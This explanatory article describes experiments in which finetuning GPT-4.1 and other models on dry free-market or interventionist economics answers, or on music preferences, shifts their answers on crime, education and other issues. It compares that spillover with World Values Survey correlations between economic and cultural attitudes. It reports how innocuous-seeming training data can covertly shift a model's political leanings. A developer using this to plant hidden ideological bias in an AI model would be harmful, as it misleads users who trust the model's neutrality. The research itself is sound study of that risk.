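# Whose ideology do language models follow when trained values spread from economics to other issues?

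## What does it mean to ask whose ideology a model follows?

When developers train a language model further on opinions about one subject, its answers on other subjects can shift too. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) showed this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They trained the model on 200 economics questions, each paired with a dry, academic answer from the free-market school. For example, the answer to a question about the best tax base for raising revenue recommended low rates on a narrow, well-defined base, and described taxes on capital and corporate profits as especially harmful to efficiency. The instructions for writing the answers ruled out political parties, politicians and culture-war topics. The researchers then tested the model on sixteen criminal justice questions, each offering a choice between a left-coded and a right-coded answer.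 The original model picked the left-coded answer 96 per cent of the time, and the retrained model picked it 51 per cent of the time.

In this kind of further training, called finetuning, a developer continues training a finished model on a small set of examples. A language model produces text by using a very large set of adjustable numbers to calculate which words are likely to come next. During finetuning, a program compares the model's output on each example with the wanted answer and adjusts the numbers to make that answer more probable. Graham and colleagues made four passes through their 200 examples. The same numbers also produce the model's answers about prisons, abortion and holidays, so finetuning on economics can also change those answers. Spillover, which Graham and colleagues call ideological generalisation, is a change in a model's answers on topics absent from its finetuning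 data.

When training a model on economic issues also shifts its views on crime, the direction of that shift needs explaining, because a paragraph about consumption taxes does not mention prison sentences. An American reader may find the shift unsurprising, because politicians in the United States who promise low taxes often promise tough sentencing too. But a bundle, a set of positions on different issues that tend to go together in some population, differs from place to place. Using survey data from ninety-nine nations, *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) found that free-market views went with liberal cultural views in more countries than they went with conservative ones.

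When training a model on economic issues also shifts its answers on other issues, asking whose ideology it follows means asking which population's bundle of views this spillover resembles. The pattern may match how views go together among Americans, Finns or Poles, or it may match no particular population. The comparison concerns only the model's answers, so it does not assume that the model believes anything or has a party.

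### Two dimensions and the sign of a correlation

Researchers commonly sort political opinions along two dimensions. The economic dimension covers views on redistribution, welfare, markets and state ownership. The cultural dimension covers views on sexual morality, immigration, gender roles, tradition and authority. Support for free markets and private ownership counts as economically right-wing, while support for traditional morality and restricted immigration counts as culturally right-wing. Crime fits roughly within the cultural dimension. A review that Malka and colleagues quote lists the punishment of wrongdoers among social issues, along with reproduction and relations with outsiders. But crime is only one part of the cultural dimension, and a model could change its answers on sentencing without changing its answers on abortion.

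Two hypothetical people, Carol and Marek, fill in the same political questionnaire. Both want lower taxes, a smaller welfare state and privately owned railways, and they give the same answer to every economic question. But Carol also wants to restrict abortion, cut immigration and lengthen prison sentences, while Marek wants the opposite on all three. Each has a consistent reason. Carol thinks people should answer for their own choices, in business and in court, and Marek thinks the state should stay out of people's private lives as well as their finances. Someone who knew only their economic views could not tell which of them held which views on the other issues.

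Both types are fairly familiar. *The 12 Item Social and Economic Conservatism Scale (SECS)*, a 2013 paper presenting a questionnaire of this sort, gives some libertarians as an example of people who are economically conservative but socially liberal, and some populists as an example of the reverse.

Suppose most people in a country resemble either Carol or her mirror image, a culturally liberal supporter of redistribution. That country has a right-left structure, in which free-market views go with cultural conservatism and redistributive views go with cultural liberalism. If most people instead resemble either Marek or his mirror image, a traditionalist who wants a generous welfare state, the country has a protection-freedom structure. Malka and colleagues chose that name because one side wants custom to protect people in private life and the state to protect them in economic life, while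 the other side wants freedom from both.

A single number, the correlation coefficient *r*, distinguishes the two structures. Give each person *i* an economic score *e* and a cultural score *c*, and write *ē* and *c̄* for the averages. Then

r = Σ(eᵢ − ē)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σ(eᵢ − ē)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²]

Malka and colleagues score every attitude from 0 to 1, with higher numbers further to the right. A person adds a positive amount to the numerator if both their scores are on the same side of the average, and a negative amount if they are on opposite sides. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. For example, four people with economic scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 and cultural scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have an *r* of 0.99. Reversing the order of the cultural scores changes *r* to −0.99. With this scoring, a positive *r* means a right-left structure and a negative *r* means a protection-freedom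 structure. An *r* near zero means that people's economic and cultural views have almost no linear relationship.

Real populations are much less tidy than four invented people. The square of *r* gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1 per cent of it and a correlation of 0.4 for 16 per cent. A large survey can therefore establish beyond reasonable doubt whether a correlation is positive or negative, even when it is too weak to predict what any one person thinks. An *r* near zero can also result from combining two groups with opposite correlations. If people who follow politics closely lean towards a right-left structure and everybody else leans the other way, the national figure may describe neither group, so survey researchers often take account of political engagement, which means how interested a person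 is in politics and how much it matters to them.

### What holds a bundle together

Correlation describes a bundle of attitudes but doesn't explain why it exists. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) is the classic discussion of this problem. Converse used the word "constraint" for whatever ties a person's ideas together, and gave it two meanings. Static constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one of them. For example, an observer who learned that an American opposes expanding Social Security, the public pension scheme, would guess that the same person opposes nationalising industry and steeply progressive income tax. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one idea would require, in the person's own mind, a compensating change in another.

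Spillover in a model is the counterpart of dynamic constraint, in which changing one set of answers changes others. Survey correlations measure static constraint, or which views people tend to hold together. A person may hold a perfectly matched set of views and still change their mind about tax without reconsidering prisons. Coppock and Green (2022) point out in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* that researchers have written a great deal about static constraint but rarely studied dynamic constraint. A model whose spillover matches a country's survey correlations has therefore reproduced the country's pattern of opinion, but not necessarily how people there change their minds.

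Converse considered logical, psychological and social sources of constraint, and thought that logic explained the least and society the most. His example of logical constraint is that nobody can consistently want higher public spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance all at once. But people can be inconsistent, and he reported that Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be more insistent on tax cuts. Logic constrains people's views only when they compare them, and most political ideas, such as views on taxes and on prison sentences, have no strict logical connection.

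Psychological constraint comes from what Converse called "crowning postures", broad premises about human beings and society that make many narrower opinions feel as if they follow from one another. His example is belief in the survival of the fittest. Carol's principle of answering for one's choices and Marek's principle of leaving people alone would be others. Even when opinions strongly feel as if they belong together, that feeling can be a poor guide to which opinions other people will combine. Converse described the Shakers, an American religious community that practised plain dress, celibacy and common ownership. They loved machines and built an early version of the washing machine, though a visitor who had learned about such sects from the Amish would expect them to shun machines.

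Converse traces social constraint to two sources. People in the same position in society share interests and information, so they come to share opinions that have little else in common. A very small number of people also combine ideas into what look like natural wholes, which then spread through the public in "packages". Most people who receive a package learn which ideas go together, but far fewer learn why. Converse expected a large majority of Americans to know that communists were atheists, but he would have been surprised if more than a quarter even tried to explain the connection. Packages also change over time. By the 1960s, the American temperance movement looked like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but about eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left, and its supporters argued for that alliance equally well.

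A language model learns from text, which is full of information about which opinions go together. The social account of constraint is therefore an obvious candidate for explaining spillover, but it also makes the phrase "the American bundle" ambiguous. In Converse's national sample from the 1950s, only 2½ per cent of people actively judged politics by an abstract standard such as liberal against conservative. One man he describes called himself a strong Socialist, because Socialists stood up for the working man, but felt just as strongly that private business should run housing and electric power. Constraint may have grown since then, but Coppock and Green cite an estimate by Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, that only about 20 to 40 per cent of the American public holds opinions that are constrained in the static sense. The bundle that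 a foreigner would recognise as American belongs to politicians, commentators and committed partisans, while many other Americans hold opinions that are less closely tied together.

### Four rival answers

Suppose we finetune a model on free-market economics. Four accounts of whose ideology it then follows make different predictions about its positions on other issues.

The model may follow the American partisan bundle. This is a natural suspicion about a model that an American company built and researchers tested in English. If it is right, free-market finetuning should push the model towards all the positions of committed Republicans, including those that few people outside the United States would connect with tax policy. Gun ownership is a good test, as is any other issue on which American conservatives differ from conservatives elsewhere. The direction should stay the same when the questions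 are in another language or about another country, because on this account the model applies the same bundle everywhere.

Or the model may follow politically engaged people across rich democracies, not just Americans. Parties in many of these countries combine support for free markets with cultural tradition, the news media describe politics in those terms, and people who follow the news learn the combination. In Finland, *Economic Attitudes, Social Attitudes and Their Psychological Underpinnings* (Lönnqvist and Kivikangas, 2019) found a correlation of 0.41 between right-wing economic attitudes and social conservatism among candidates in local elections, although the country's general public keeps the two dimensions separate. If the model follows this group, finetuning should move it to the cultural right on issues disputed across rich democracies, such as immigration and gender roles, but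 move it little on guns. The language of the question should again make no difference.

A third possibility is that the link lies in human psychology, or in the ideas themselves, and that models pick it up because people everywhere write in ways that reflect it. One tradition in psychology, which Malka and colleagues trace to Theodor Adorno and his co-authors in 1950, holds that a need for security and certainty makes people defend both traditional conduct and the existing economic order. If so, a model finetuned on free-market answers should shift to the cultural right in every language and national setting. A newer school holds that people who need security may want both tradition and a welfare state. In that case, free-market answers indicate a weaker need for security, and the finetuned model should become more liberal on culture. The psychological explanation therefore makes no prediction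 until we specify which theory it relies on. The explanation based on the ideas themselves has a similar problem, because Carol and Marek each have a principle that covers both tax and crime. At best, it predicts that the model will shift only on issues covered by some shared principle.

Finally, the model may follow a different bundle for each country or language. People's opinions can be tightly connected without lining up from left to right. *Not Your Mama's Ideology (But Close)*, a 2026 article on post-communist Europe, allows for belief systems whose logic comes from a particular political context. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to take the side whose language the prompt uses. If spillover also varies by country or language, the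 same finetuned model should move to the cultural right on questions about Ohio and to the cultural left on questions about a country with a protection-freedom structure. Language and country would need separate tests, since countries such as Spain and Peru share a language.

The shift on criminal justice fits all but one of these accounts. The American bundle, the bundle of engaged people in rich democracies, and Adorno's side of the psychological argument all predict that a free-market model will grow less left-wing on crime when asked in English. A local bundle predicts the same if the model treats a question in English as a question about America. Only the protection-seeking theory predicts the opposite. To tell the others apart, researchers need issues on which American partisans differ from their counterparts abroad, and they need the same questions set in countries where people like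 Marek outnumber people like Carol. Even then the result may be mixed, with a model following American partisans on guns and another group on immigration.

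## What happens to a model's other opinions when it is finetuned on economics?

Before we can tell whose ideology a finetuned model follows, we need to know which of its opinions moved, how far they moved, and whether the economics caused the change. Any finetuning changes a model's style, and a model trained on 200 confident academic answers might become more confident about everything. To control for this, Graham and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 three separate times on the same 200 questions, changing only the answers.

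### One set of questions, three sets of answers

Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, wrote all the answers. Graham and colleagues chose another company's model because a model can pass traits to a copy of itself through training text, even when readers wouldn't notice those traits in the text. A single request produced all three answers to each question, so the three datasets differ in little but viewpoint. The instructions described a free-market school, with economists such as Milton Friedman, that stresses incentives and government failures, and an interventionist school, with economists such as Joseph Stiglitz, that stresses inequality and market failures. The third answer had to be balanced, like one from a textbook. All three had to sound equally credible and avoid party politics, culture-war topics, and moral language about fairness or freedom.

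The answers to the question about the best tax base show how dry the results were. The free-market answer favours low rates on a narrow base. The interventionist answer recommends taxing all income, including capital gains, dividends and transfers of wealth, and argues that spending on enforcement earns a high return. The balanced answer says that taxing goods people keep buying when the price rises is efficient, but that many of those goods are necessities, which makes such taxes unfair, and that estimates of how people respond vary.

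Each finetuning example contained a question and an answer, but not the instructions that Claude had followed or any label marking the answer as left-wing or right-wing. Graham and colleagues read every answer to check that it stayed on topic, searched the text for stray keywords, and ran each dataset through OpenAI's screening for harmful content.

### How far the other answers moved

Graham and colleagues tested the models on about 500 prompts, some openly political and others about matters such as technology habits. Another copy of GPT-4.1 acted as judge. It gave each answer a score between 0 for strongly right-leaning and 1 for strongly left-leaning, and its instructions told it to count implicit signals, such as an emphasis on individual responsibility. This scale runs in the opposite direction to the one that Malka and colleagues use for survey answers, so here a negative shift is a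 move to the right. For a prompt *p* in category *k*, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, finetuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, baseline)

where s̄ is the average score of five answers to the same prompt. Averaging over all the prompts in a category gives the shift for that category. For example, the baseline scored 0.65 on criminal justice and the free-market model shifted by −0.32, which put it at about 0.33. It had been moderately left of the midpoint and was now about as far to the right of it.

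Across ten categories of ideological questions, the free-market model shifted by −0.20 on average and the interventionist model by +0.20. These means come from Graham and colleagues' comparison of different judges. Their comparison of workplace-style datasets gives slightly smaller means for the same models, −0.19 and +0.17. Both models moved in the expected direction in all ten categories. The table below shows six of the ten and a negative control, a set of questions that ideology should not affect, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

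| Questions about | Free-market model | Interventionist model | Balanced control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 (−0.42 to −0.22) | +0.20 (+0.15 to +0.24) | −0.11 (−0.14 to −0.09) |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 (−0.34 to −0.16) | +0.17 (+0.12 to +0.22) | −0.10 (−0.13 to −0.08) |
| Education | −0.21 (−0.31 to −0.11) | +0.19 (+0.13 to +0.25) | −0.06 (−0.09 to −0.03) |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 (−0.26 to −0.06) | +0.23 (+0.20 to +0.26) | −0.05 (−0.07 to −0.03) |
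| Moral foundations | −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.09) | +0.16 (+0.12 to +0.21) | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.01) |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 (−0.18 to −0.08) | +0.20 (+0.17 to +0.23) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
| Hobbies and games (negative control) | −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.01) | +0.05 (+0.02 to +0.07) | 0.00 (0.00 to +0.01) |

The intervals come from resampling the prompts 10,000 times, so they measure how much the results depend on the choice of questions. They don't measure how much the results would change if someone repeated the finetuning, because Graham and colleagues trained one model on each economics dataset. The interventionist model also moved by +0.05 on hobbies and games, the negative control. That is a quarter of its average shift on ideological questions, so some of that average may be a general change in manner that the judge scores as left-wing.

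On economics questions kept out of the training data, the free-market model moved by −0.26 and the interventionist model by +0.24. Their other opinions moved about four fifths as far, and the free-market model moved further on crime than on economics. This comparison slightly overstates the shift on crime, because the baseline started further left there and had more room to move right. Even so, the link between economic and other opinions is much stronger in these models than most surveys find between people's economic and cultural views.

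The shifts also reached eight categories of everyday questions, on topics such as food, shopping and daily routines, where they averaged about 0.13 in each direction. These results are harder to interpret, because it is much less clear what counts as a right-wing answer about food than about criminal sentencing.

A GPT-4.1 judge might favour or misread answers from models built on GPT-4.1, so Graham and colleagues had three other models score the same answers. Each found a shift in the same direction in at least 97 per cent of the cases where the original judge had found a significant one. The direction of the spillover is therefore well supported, but its size varied by judge. The average shifts were −0.14 and +0.24 when GPT-4o scored the answers, and −0.21 and +0.15 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Because the larger shift depends on the judge, the study doesn't show whether free-market or interventionist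 economics spills over more.

All the economics models scored within one percentage point of the baseline on a standard test of arithmetic word problems, so the finetuning had not simply damaged them. However, some of them, including the free-market model, gave extreme answers to provocative questions more often than the baseline did.

### The balanced control and the tone of voice

The balanced control moved to the right in all ten categories, by −0.05 on average, though it should have stayed where it was. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-wing implications compared with what GPT-4.1 normally produces. Alternatively, training on even-handed answers about economics may have made the model more even-handed in general, since its average across these categories moved from 0.58, somewhat left of the midpoint, to 0.53.

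On either reading, part of the free-market model's shift is unrelated to free-market views. Relative to the balanced control, the average shift shrinks to −0.15 for the free-market model and grows to +0.25 for the interventionist one. On criminal justice, the control also moves to the right, about a third as far as the free-market model.

The academic tone of the answers also affected how far the models shifted. Graham and colleagues had Claude rewrite every answer in the friendly style of a chat assistant while keeping each argument and its political lean. Models finetuned on these versions shifted less, by −0.13 and +0.16. The free-market model's shift on criminal justice shrank from −0.32 to −0.11, while its shifts on education and the environment hardly changed. If the model were only inferring positions from the economic arguments, the same arguments in plainer prose should have moved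 its views on crime just as far.

The rewritten balanced answers shifted their model by only −0.02, so the control is less of a problem here. The same is true of another variant, built from 62 practical questions about business finance, such as whether a company should issue bonds or borrow from a bank to pay for an acquisition. Its free-market version shifted by −0.13, its interventionist version by +0.15, and its balanced version by −0.01. This may be the most convincing economics result, because the control barely moved and the free-market and interventionist training shifted the model's views on crime and schools despite containing hardly any public policy.

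### Five examples in a prompt

A developer can also influence a model by placing examples in the prompt instead of finetuning it. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five questions and answers from the training data and presented them as its own earlier replies. They told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics, "not just economics". They repeated the test with five different random selections of examples.

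This comparison helps show where the spillover comes from. If GPT-4.1 already associates free-market economics with other right-wing views, five examples and a prompt that invites it to generalise should be enough to make it express those views.

Interventionist examples in the prompt moved the model by +0.17 on new economics questions and +0.18 on criminal justice, where the finetuned model moved only slightly further. Free-market examples moved it by −0.21 on economics but had almost no effect on other issues. The average shift over the ten ideological categories was about −0.01, and on criminal justice the model moved slightly to the left, by +0.07.

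Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting is an easy way to preview the direction in which finetuning will push a model. That holds for the interventionist examples, but prompting with free-market examples predicted the wrong direction on crime. They suggest that safety training keeps prompted models from giving the most extreme answers, which is plausible for race science but less so for ordinary questions about schools. GPT-4.1's initial left lean may also explain the difference, since interventionist examples push it further in the same direction. Whatever the reason, the original model could give free-market answers on economics when prompted without giving conservative answers on crime, and the two appeared together only after finetuning.

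### A smaller model and human authors

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3, a much smaller Google model that anyone can download. Compared with the baseline, the free-market version shifted right (−0.04) and the interventionist version shifted left (+0.09), which they describe as consistent in direction with GPT-4.1. But the balanced version also shifted right (−0.06), so on this measure, finetuning Gemma on free-market economics made it no more right-wing than finetuning it on balanced economics. The evidence for leftward spillover is much stronger. Still, a forced-choice version of the test placed the free-market model clearly to the right of the control, so the rightward effect may exist in Gemma but be too faint for the judge to detect in open-ended answers.

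Claude wrote all of this training text to instructions, and the text might contain political cues that its readers missed. To rule this out, Graham and colleagues built two datasets from pages published by American think tanks, whose own words make up nearly all of the text. The right-leaning set has 147 questions and answers from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and the left-leaning set has 92 from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress.

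The average shifts were −0.07 and +0.11. The right-leaning set is the better test of spillover because it covers only tax and economic policy, and training on it still moved answers about the environment by −0.14. The left-leaning set includes gun policy, immigration and some criminal justice, so some of its apparent spillover is a direct effect of the training. Real text can therefore produce spillover, though less than model-written text meant to represent one school of thought. The real text also comes from organisations that take part in American politics, and it may carry the habits of their side in ways that a list of banned words would not catch.

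### From country music to prison sentences

Carol, the hypothetical conservative, would say that her views on economics and crime share a principle: people should answer for their own choices. It is much harder to find a principle that connects prison sentences to country music. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 casual questions about music and two sets of answers, one expressing a preference for country and the other for pop, indie and hip-hop. They meant the first set to suggest a conservative, working-class American and the second a progressive one.

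The country-music model shifted by −0.30 on criminal justice and −0.32 on education. Its average shift over the ten ideological categories was about −0.22, slightly larger than the shift from training on twice as many examples of free-market economics. The model with the other tastes shifted by about +0.15 on average.

These answers are less controlled than the economics ones. One author wrote them in conversation with Claude, without a fixed set of instructions, and one reply recommends music for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", which is close to a statement of conservative morals. But most of the content is taste. No argument leads from liking Johnny Cash to wanting longer prison sentences, so the connection must come from knowledge of which people like what. This fits Converse's account of packages, in which people learn which opinions go together without learning why. The package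 also looks American, since country music is a sign of conservatism in few other places.

Another pair of music datasets gave a less consistent result. A model finetuned on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music moved to the right on personal relationships (−0.19), slightly to the left on the environment (+0.08), and hardly at all on crime. A model finetuned to defend popular taste moved left on almost every issue. Graham and colleagues point out that a music professor who looks down on pop does not obviously belong on the political right. A model's other opinions seem to shift toward those of the kind of person who would give the trained answers, and some kinds of people hold both left-wing and right-wing views.

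### Mixing in ordinary questions

Developers rarely finetune a model on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) attributes some side effects of narrow training to ideas shared by all the training examples. If every example pushes a model in the same direction, the push affects everything the model produces. The remedy is to mix in unrelated material. Graham and colleagues tried this by adding 200 everyday and programming questions, answered by the original GPT-4.1, to the 200 economics questions.

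The interventionist model kept about half its spillover, averaging +0.10, and still shifted significantly in all ten categories. The free-market model lost nearly all of its spillover, averaging −0.02, and shifted significantly only on the environment and on science and technology. Its shift on criminal justice disappeared. Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's original left-of-centre leaning. GPT-4.1 generated the added answers, so they would tend to pull the finetuned model back towards that leaning.

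This is fairly reassuring for anyone who finetunes models on free-market data. It also limits what we can conclude about ideology from the experiment. The rightward shift on crime, which makes the model look much like an American conservative, occurs only when the training data is all economics.

### Openly partisan answers

Researchers knew before 2026 that political finetuning can spread to other topics. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, finetuned two older models, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama-2-7B, on about 1,000 answers to questions on one topic. GPT-4 wrote the answers to reflect left-wing or right-wing principles without naming them. The study covered six topics, and the researchers filtered each topic's training questions so that none touched on the other five. GPT-4 then classified the finetuned models'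 answers as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning.

Immigration and gender, two of the topics tested, are central to the cultural dimension, but none of the ten ideological categories that Graham and colleagues used is devoted to either. After GPT-3.5 was trained on right-leaning answers about the economy, its share of right-leaning answers rose from 31 to 82 per cent on immigration, from 2 to 54 per cent on gender and sexuality, and from 3 to 71 per cent on race.

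These shifts are very large, but the test made them more likely. The model was told to give a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", so it had to choose a side, and it had just been trained on one. The training answers were also meant to express right-wing values, whereas Graham and colleagues had tried to remove everything except economics. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they define left and right by US politics. A follow-up by Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, uses five positions instead of two, from Progressive-Left to Conservative-Right, but these are also American.

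Not every result followed the pattern among American partisans, whose views on immigration and guns are among the most closely linked. When Chen and colleagues finetuned Llama-2 on right-leaning answers about immigration, the share of its answers about crime and guns that leaned right fell from 46 to 27 per cent. The same training raised that share from 33 to 76 per cent in GPT-3.5, a larger model.

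The two studies also had different results when the training data was diluted with other examples. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers about gender with about fifty times as many general examples, and Llama-2's answers on other topics still shifted substantially. In the study by Graham and colleagues, adding one neutral example for each economics example removed most of the free-market effect. The models and tests differ, so the cause is uncertain, but openly partisan answers probably give a model a much stronger signal than dry economics does. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also found spillover to other topics after finetuning on a political topic (*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*).

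### Sports teams that did not split

If American stereotypes about music can move a model's politics, stereotypes about sport might too. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every training example asked the model for its favourite sports team. Terry finetuned one version on 99 answers naming teams from the American South and another on 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

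Both finetuned models changed in similar ways. Terry asked them and the original model to answer nine political questions, such as how much they supported gay marriage, with a number from 0 to 9. The original model put at least 95 per cent of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine. The finetuned models spread theirs much more widely. Both supported the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and abortion, a liberal one, more than the original did. When Terry asked them to explain their more surprising numbers, some replies defended the number, some contradicted it, and some were nonsense.

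Terry suggests that the models may have learned only to express opinions, since every training example does so and the original model usually declines to. They may also have become less coherent. Without a third model trained on equally opinionated material that isn't regional, it is hard to tell whether either happened. The two lists of teams may also have been similar, because states such as Georgia and Florida are both Southern and coastal.

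The sports training set gave the models much less information than the music set, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The music answers respond to 100 different questions, often with reasons and in a recognisable voice, while the sports answers just give a name in response to one repeated question. An association that Americans would recognise is evidently not enough to produce spillover. The training text may have to suggest a whole person before the model's other answers change to match. Terry's experiment is therefore weak evidence against the American bundle, but it is better evidence that these experiments need a comparison model. Someone who had trained only the Southern model and seen its new support for gun rights might have concluded that Southern football makes models conservative. Only the comparison with the coastal model reveals the mistake, and the balanced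 control is essential in the economics experiments for the same reason.

### Does spillover fade with distance?

Finetuning on economics might simply have the most effect on subjects that are close to economics in meaning, in which case no population's bundle of opinions is needed to explain these results. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, gives this idea some support. Models finetuned on liberal and conservative conversations showed smaller ideological shifts as the test questions became less similar to the training data, although the shifts still affected a task that measured gender bias. Finetuning on documents that presented facts about subjects such as factory farming and the gig economy changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions but had no effect on more distant ones.

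The second finding may help explain why the economics data worked as well as it did. The answers in Graham and colleagues' datasets are dry, but they make recommendations and appear as the model's own replies in a conversation, which makes them closer to stated preferences than to encyclopedia entries.

The first finding fits their results only in part. The negative control moved least and everyday topics moved less than ideological ones, as expected if finetuning has less effect on topics further from economics. But the interventionist model moved further on history before 1900 (+0.23) than on the environment (+0.17), even though the environment has much more to do with taxes and regulation. The free-market model moved further on crime than on economics itself. Finetuning on country music, which has little to do with sentencing policy, moved the model's answers on crime almost as much as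 finetuning on free-market economics did.

Issues can be linked politically even when their subjects have little in common. In some populations, for example, the same people hold strong, matching views on taxes and prisons. The music experiment suggests that models draw on information about who believes what, as well as on similarity of meaning, and that this information differs between Warsaw and Houston. If spillover depended only on meaning, a free-market model would move most on regulation and trade, less on crime, and hardly at all on taste, whatever country its training text came from. The music results are hard to explain that way.

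## Do economic and cultural views go together in most countries?

Free-market finetuning moved GPT-4.1 to the right on crime and schools, so its answers came to resemble those of Carol, the hypothetical conservative who wants low taxes and long prison sentences. How typical she is of real people depends on the country. Malka and colleagues measured this with data from the World Values Survey, which has run national surveys around the world since the early 1980s. They used 229 surveys carried out in ninety-nine nations between 1989 and 2014, with 325,802 respondents in all. The surveys cover every inhabited continent and include each of the world's ten most populous nations at least twice.

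### What the survey asked

Two measures capture economic opinion. The first, social welfare, averages answers to two questions: whether incomes should be more equal or should differ more to reward effort, and whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people. The second uses one question, about whether private or government ownership of business should increase.

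The first of the three cultural measures, sexual morality, averages respondents' ratings of how far abortion and homosexuality can be justified. The second, on immigration, is how freely they think the government should let foreigners come to work, from admitting anyone to admitting nobody. The third, on women's role, is whether they think men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.

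Suppose a respondent rates abortion 3 and homosexuality 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means always justifiable. Malka and colleagues convert answers to a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores further right. The two ratings become 0.78 and 1, which average to a sexual morality score of 0.89. The same person picks 4 on the scale from equal to unequal incomes and 2 on the scale from government to personal responsibility. Those answers become 0.33 and 0.11, which average to a social welfare score of 0.22. This respondent is well to the right on culture and well to the left on economics.

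Two of the three cultural measures are partly about work. Someone who fears losing their job might want to keep out foreign workers and get more help from the state without caring much about tradition, so any link between those answers could have an economic cause. The sexual morality questions don't have this problem. None of the measures deals with crime, the subject on which the free-market model shifted furthest.

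### Weak links that more often run the other way

Malka and colleagues correlated each cultural measure with each economic measure within each nation. A positive correlation indicates a right-left structure. The table shows the average correlation for each pair and the share of nations where it was statistically significant in either direction.

| Cultural and economic measure | Nations | Average correlation | Significantly positive | Significantly negative |
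|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality and social welfare | 98 | −0.027 | 15.3% | 37.8% |
| Sexual morality and business ownership | 96 | −0.023 | 20.8% | 35.4% |
| Immigration and social welfare | 81 | −0.046 | 11.1% | 46.9% |
| Immigration and business ownership | 81 | −0.058 | 7.4% | 58.0% |
| Women's role and social welfare | 98 | −0.013 | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| Women's role and business ownership | 97 | −0.023 | 8.2% | 34.0% |

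All six averages are negative, and significantly negative correlations outnumber significantly positive ones for every pair. Opposition to immigration has the clearest link with left-wing economics. But even in the pair with the strongest average correlation, −0.058, one attitude accounts for only about a third of one per cent of the variation in the other. Depending on the pair, 35 to 58 per cent of countries have no significant correlation. In most countries, you can therefore tell very little about a person's cultural views from their economic views, and where a link is detectable, it usually runs opposite to Carol's.

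Many of the negative correlations come from formerly communist countries. Without those countries, negative correlations still clearly outnumber positive ones for immigration and women's role, but the two are nearly even for sexual morality.

Social class alone might produce a negative correlation, because people with less money and education tend to be further left on economics and further right on culture. To check this, Malka and colleagues predicted economic attitudes from cultural ones while holding sex, age, education and household income constant. Four of the six relationships remained significantly negative, and the other two were close to zero. The strongest was again between immigration and business ownership. A person who would admit no foreign workers scored 0.057 lower on ownership than an otherwise similar person who would admit anyone, or about half a point on the original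 ten-point question. When the researchers instead predicted cultural attitudes from economic ones, three relationships were significantly negative and none was significantly positive.

### Could careless answers hide a stronger link?

People misread survey questions, guess, or give a different answer than they would have given last week. These random errors pull correlations towards zero, so a weak correlation may hide a stronger link between the underlying attitudes. The effect is larger when a measure is less reliable, meaning that less of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between people.

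When a measure averages two similar questions, the correlation *r* between them gives an estimate:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The two welfare questions have an average correlation of 0.222 within a survey, which gives a reliability of 0.444 / 1.222, or about 0.36. Abortion and homosexuality correlate at 0.414, which gives about 0.59. To estimate the correlation without random error, we divide the observed figure by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

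−0.027 / √(0.36 × 0.59) ≈ −0.06

The correction more than doubles the estimate, but the link is still very weak. It can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one, because it only divides by a positive number. Noisy answers may therefore make the connection between economic and cultural views look weaker than it is, but correcting for them does not reveal a worldwide right-left structure.

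This calculation assumes that errors on different questions are unrelated, which may be false if some people favour high numbers whatever the subject. A high number is the liberal answer on abortion and homosexuality and the right-wing answer on both welfare questions, so this habit would create a spurious negative correlation. But on business ownership, a high number means more government ownership, so the habit would create a spurious positive correlation. Sexual morality has almost the same average correlation with ownership as with welfare, so the habit can't explain both results.

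### Where the right-left structure appears

For four of the six pairs, Malka and colleagues found that the link between cultural and economic conservatism was significantly more positive, or less negative, among more politically engaged people.

Engagement made more difference in developed countries for all six pairs, although the pattern was statistically significant for only four. The researchers measured development with the United Nations Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Among less engaged people, and among engaged people in less developed countries, cultural conservatism tended to go with slightly left-wing economics. Among highly engaged people in highly developed countries, the relationship was flat or slightly positive.

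Traditionalism gave a more consistent result. Malka and colleagues measured traditionalism as a nation's average disapproval of abortion and homosexuality, which ranged from 0.25 in Sweden to 0.98 in Bangladesh, with only 11 per cent of nations below the midpoint of 0.5. For all six pairs, engagement moved people significantly further towards a right-left structure in less traditional countries.

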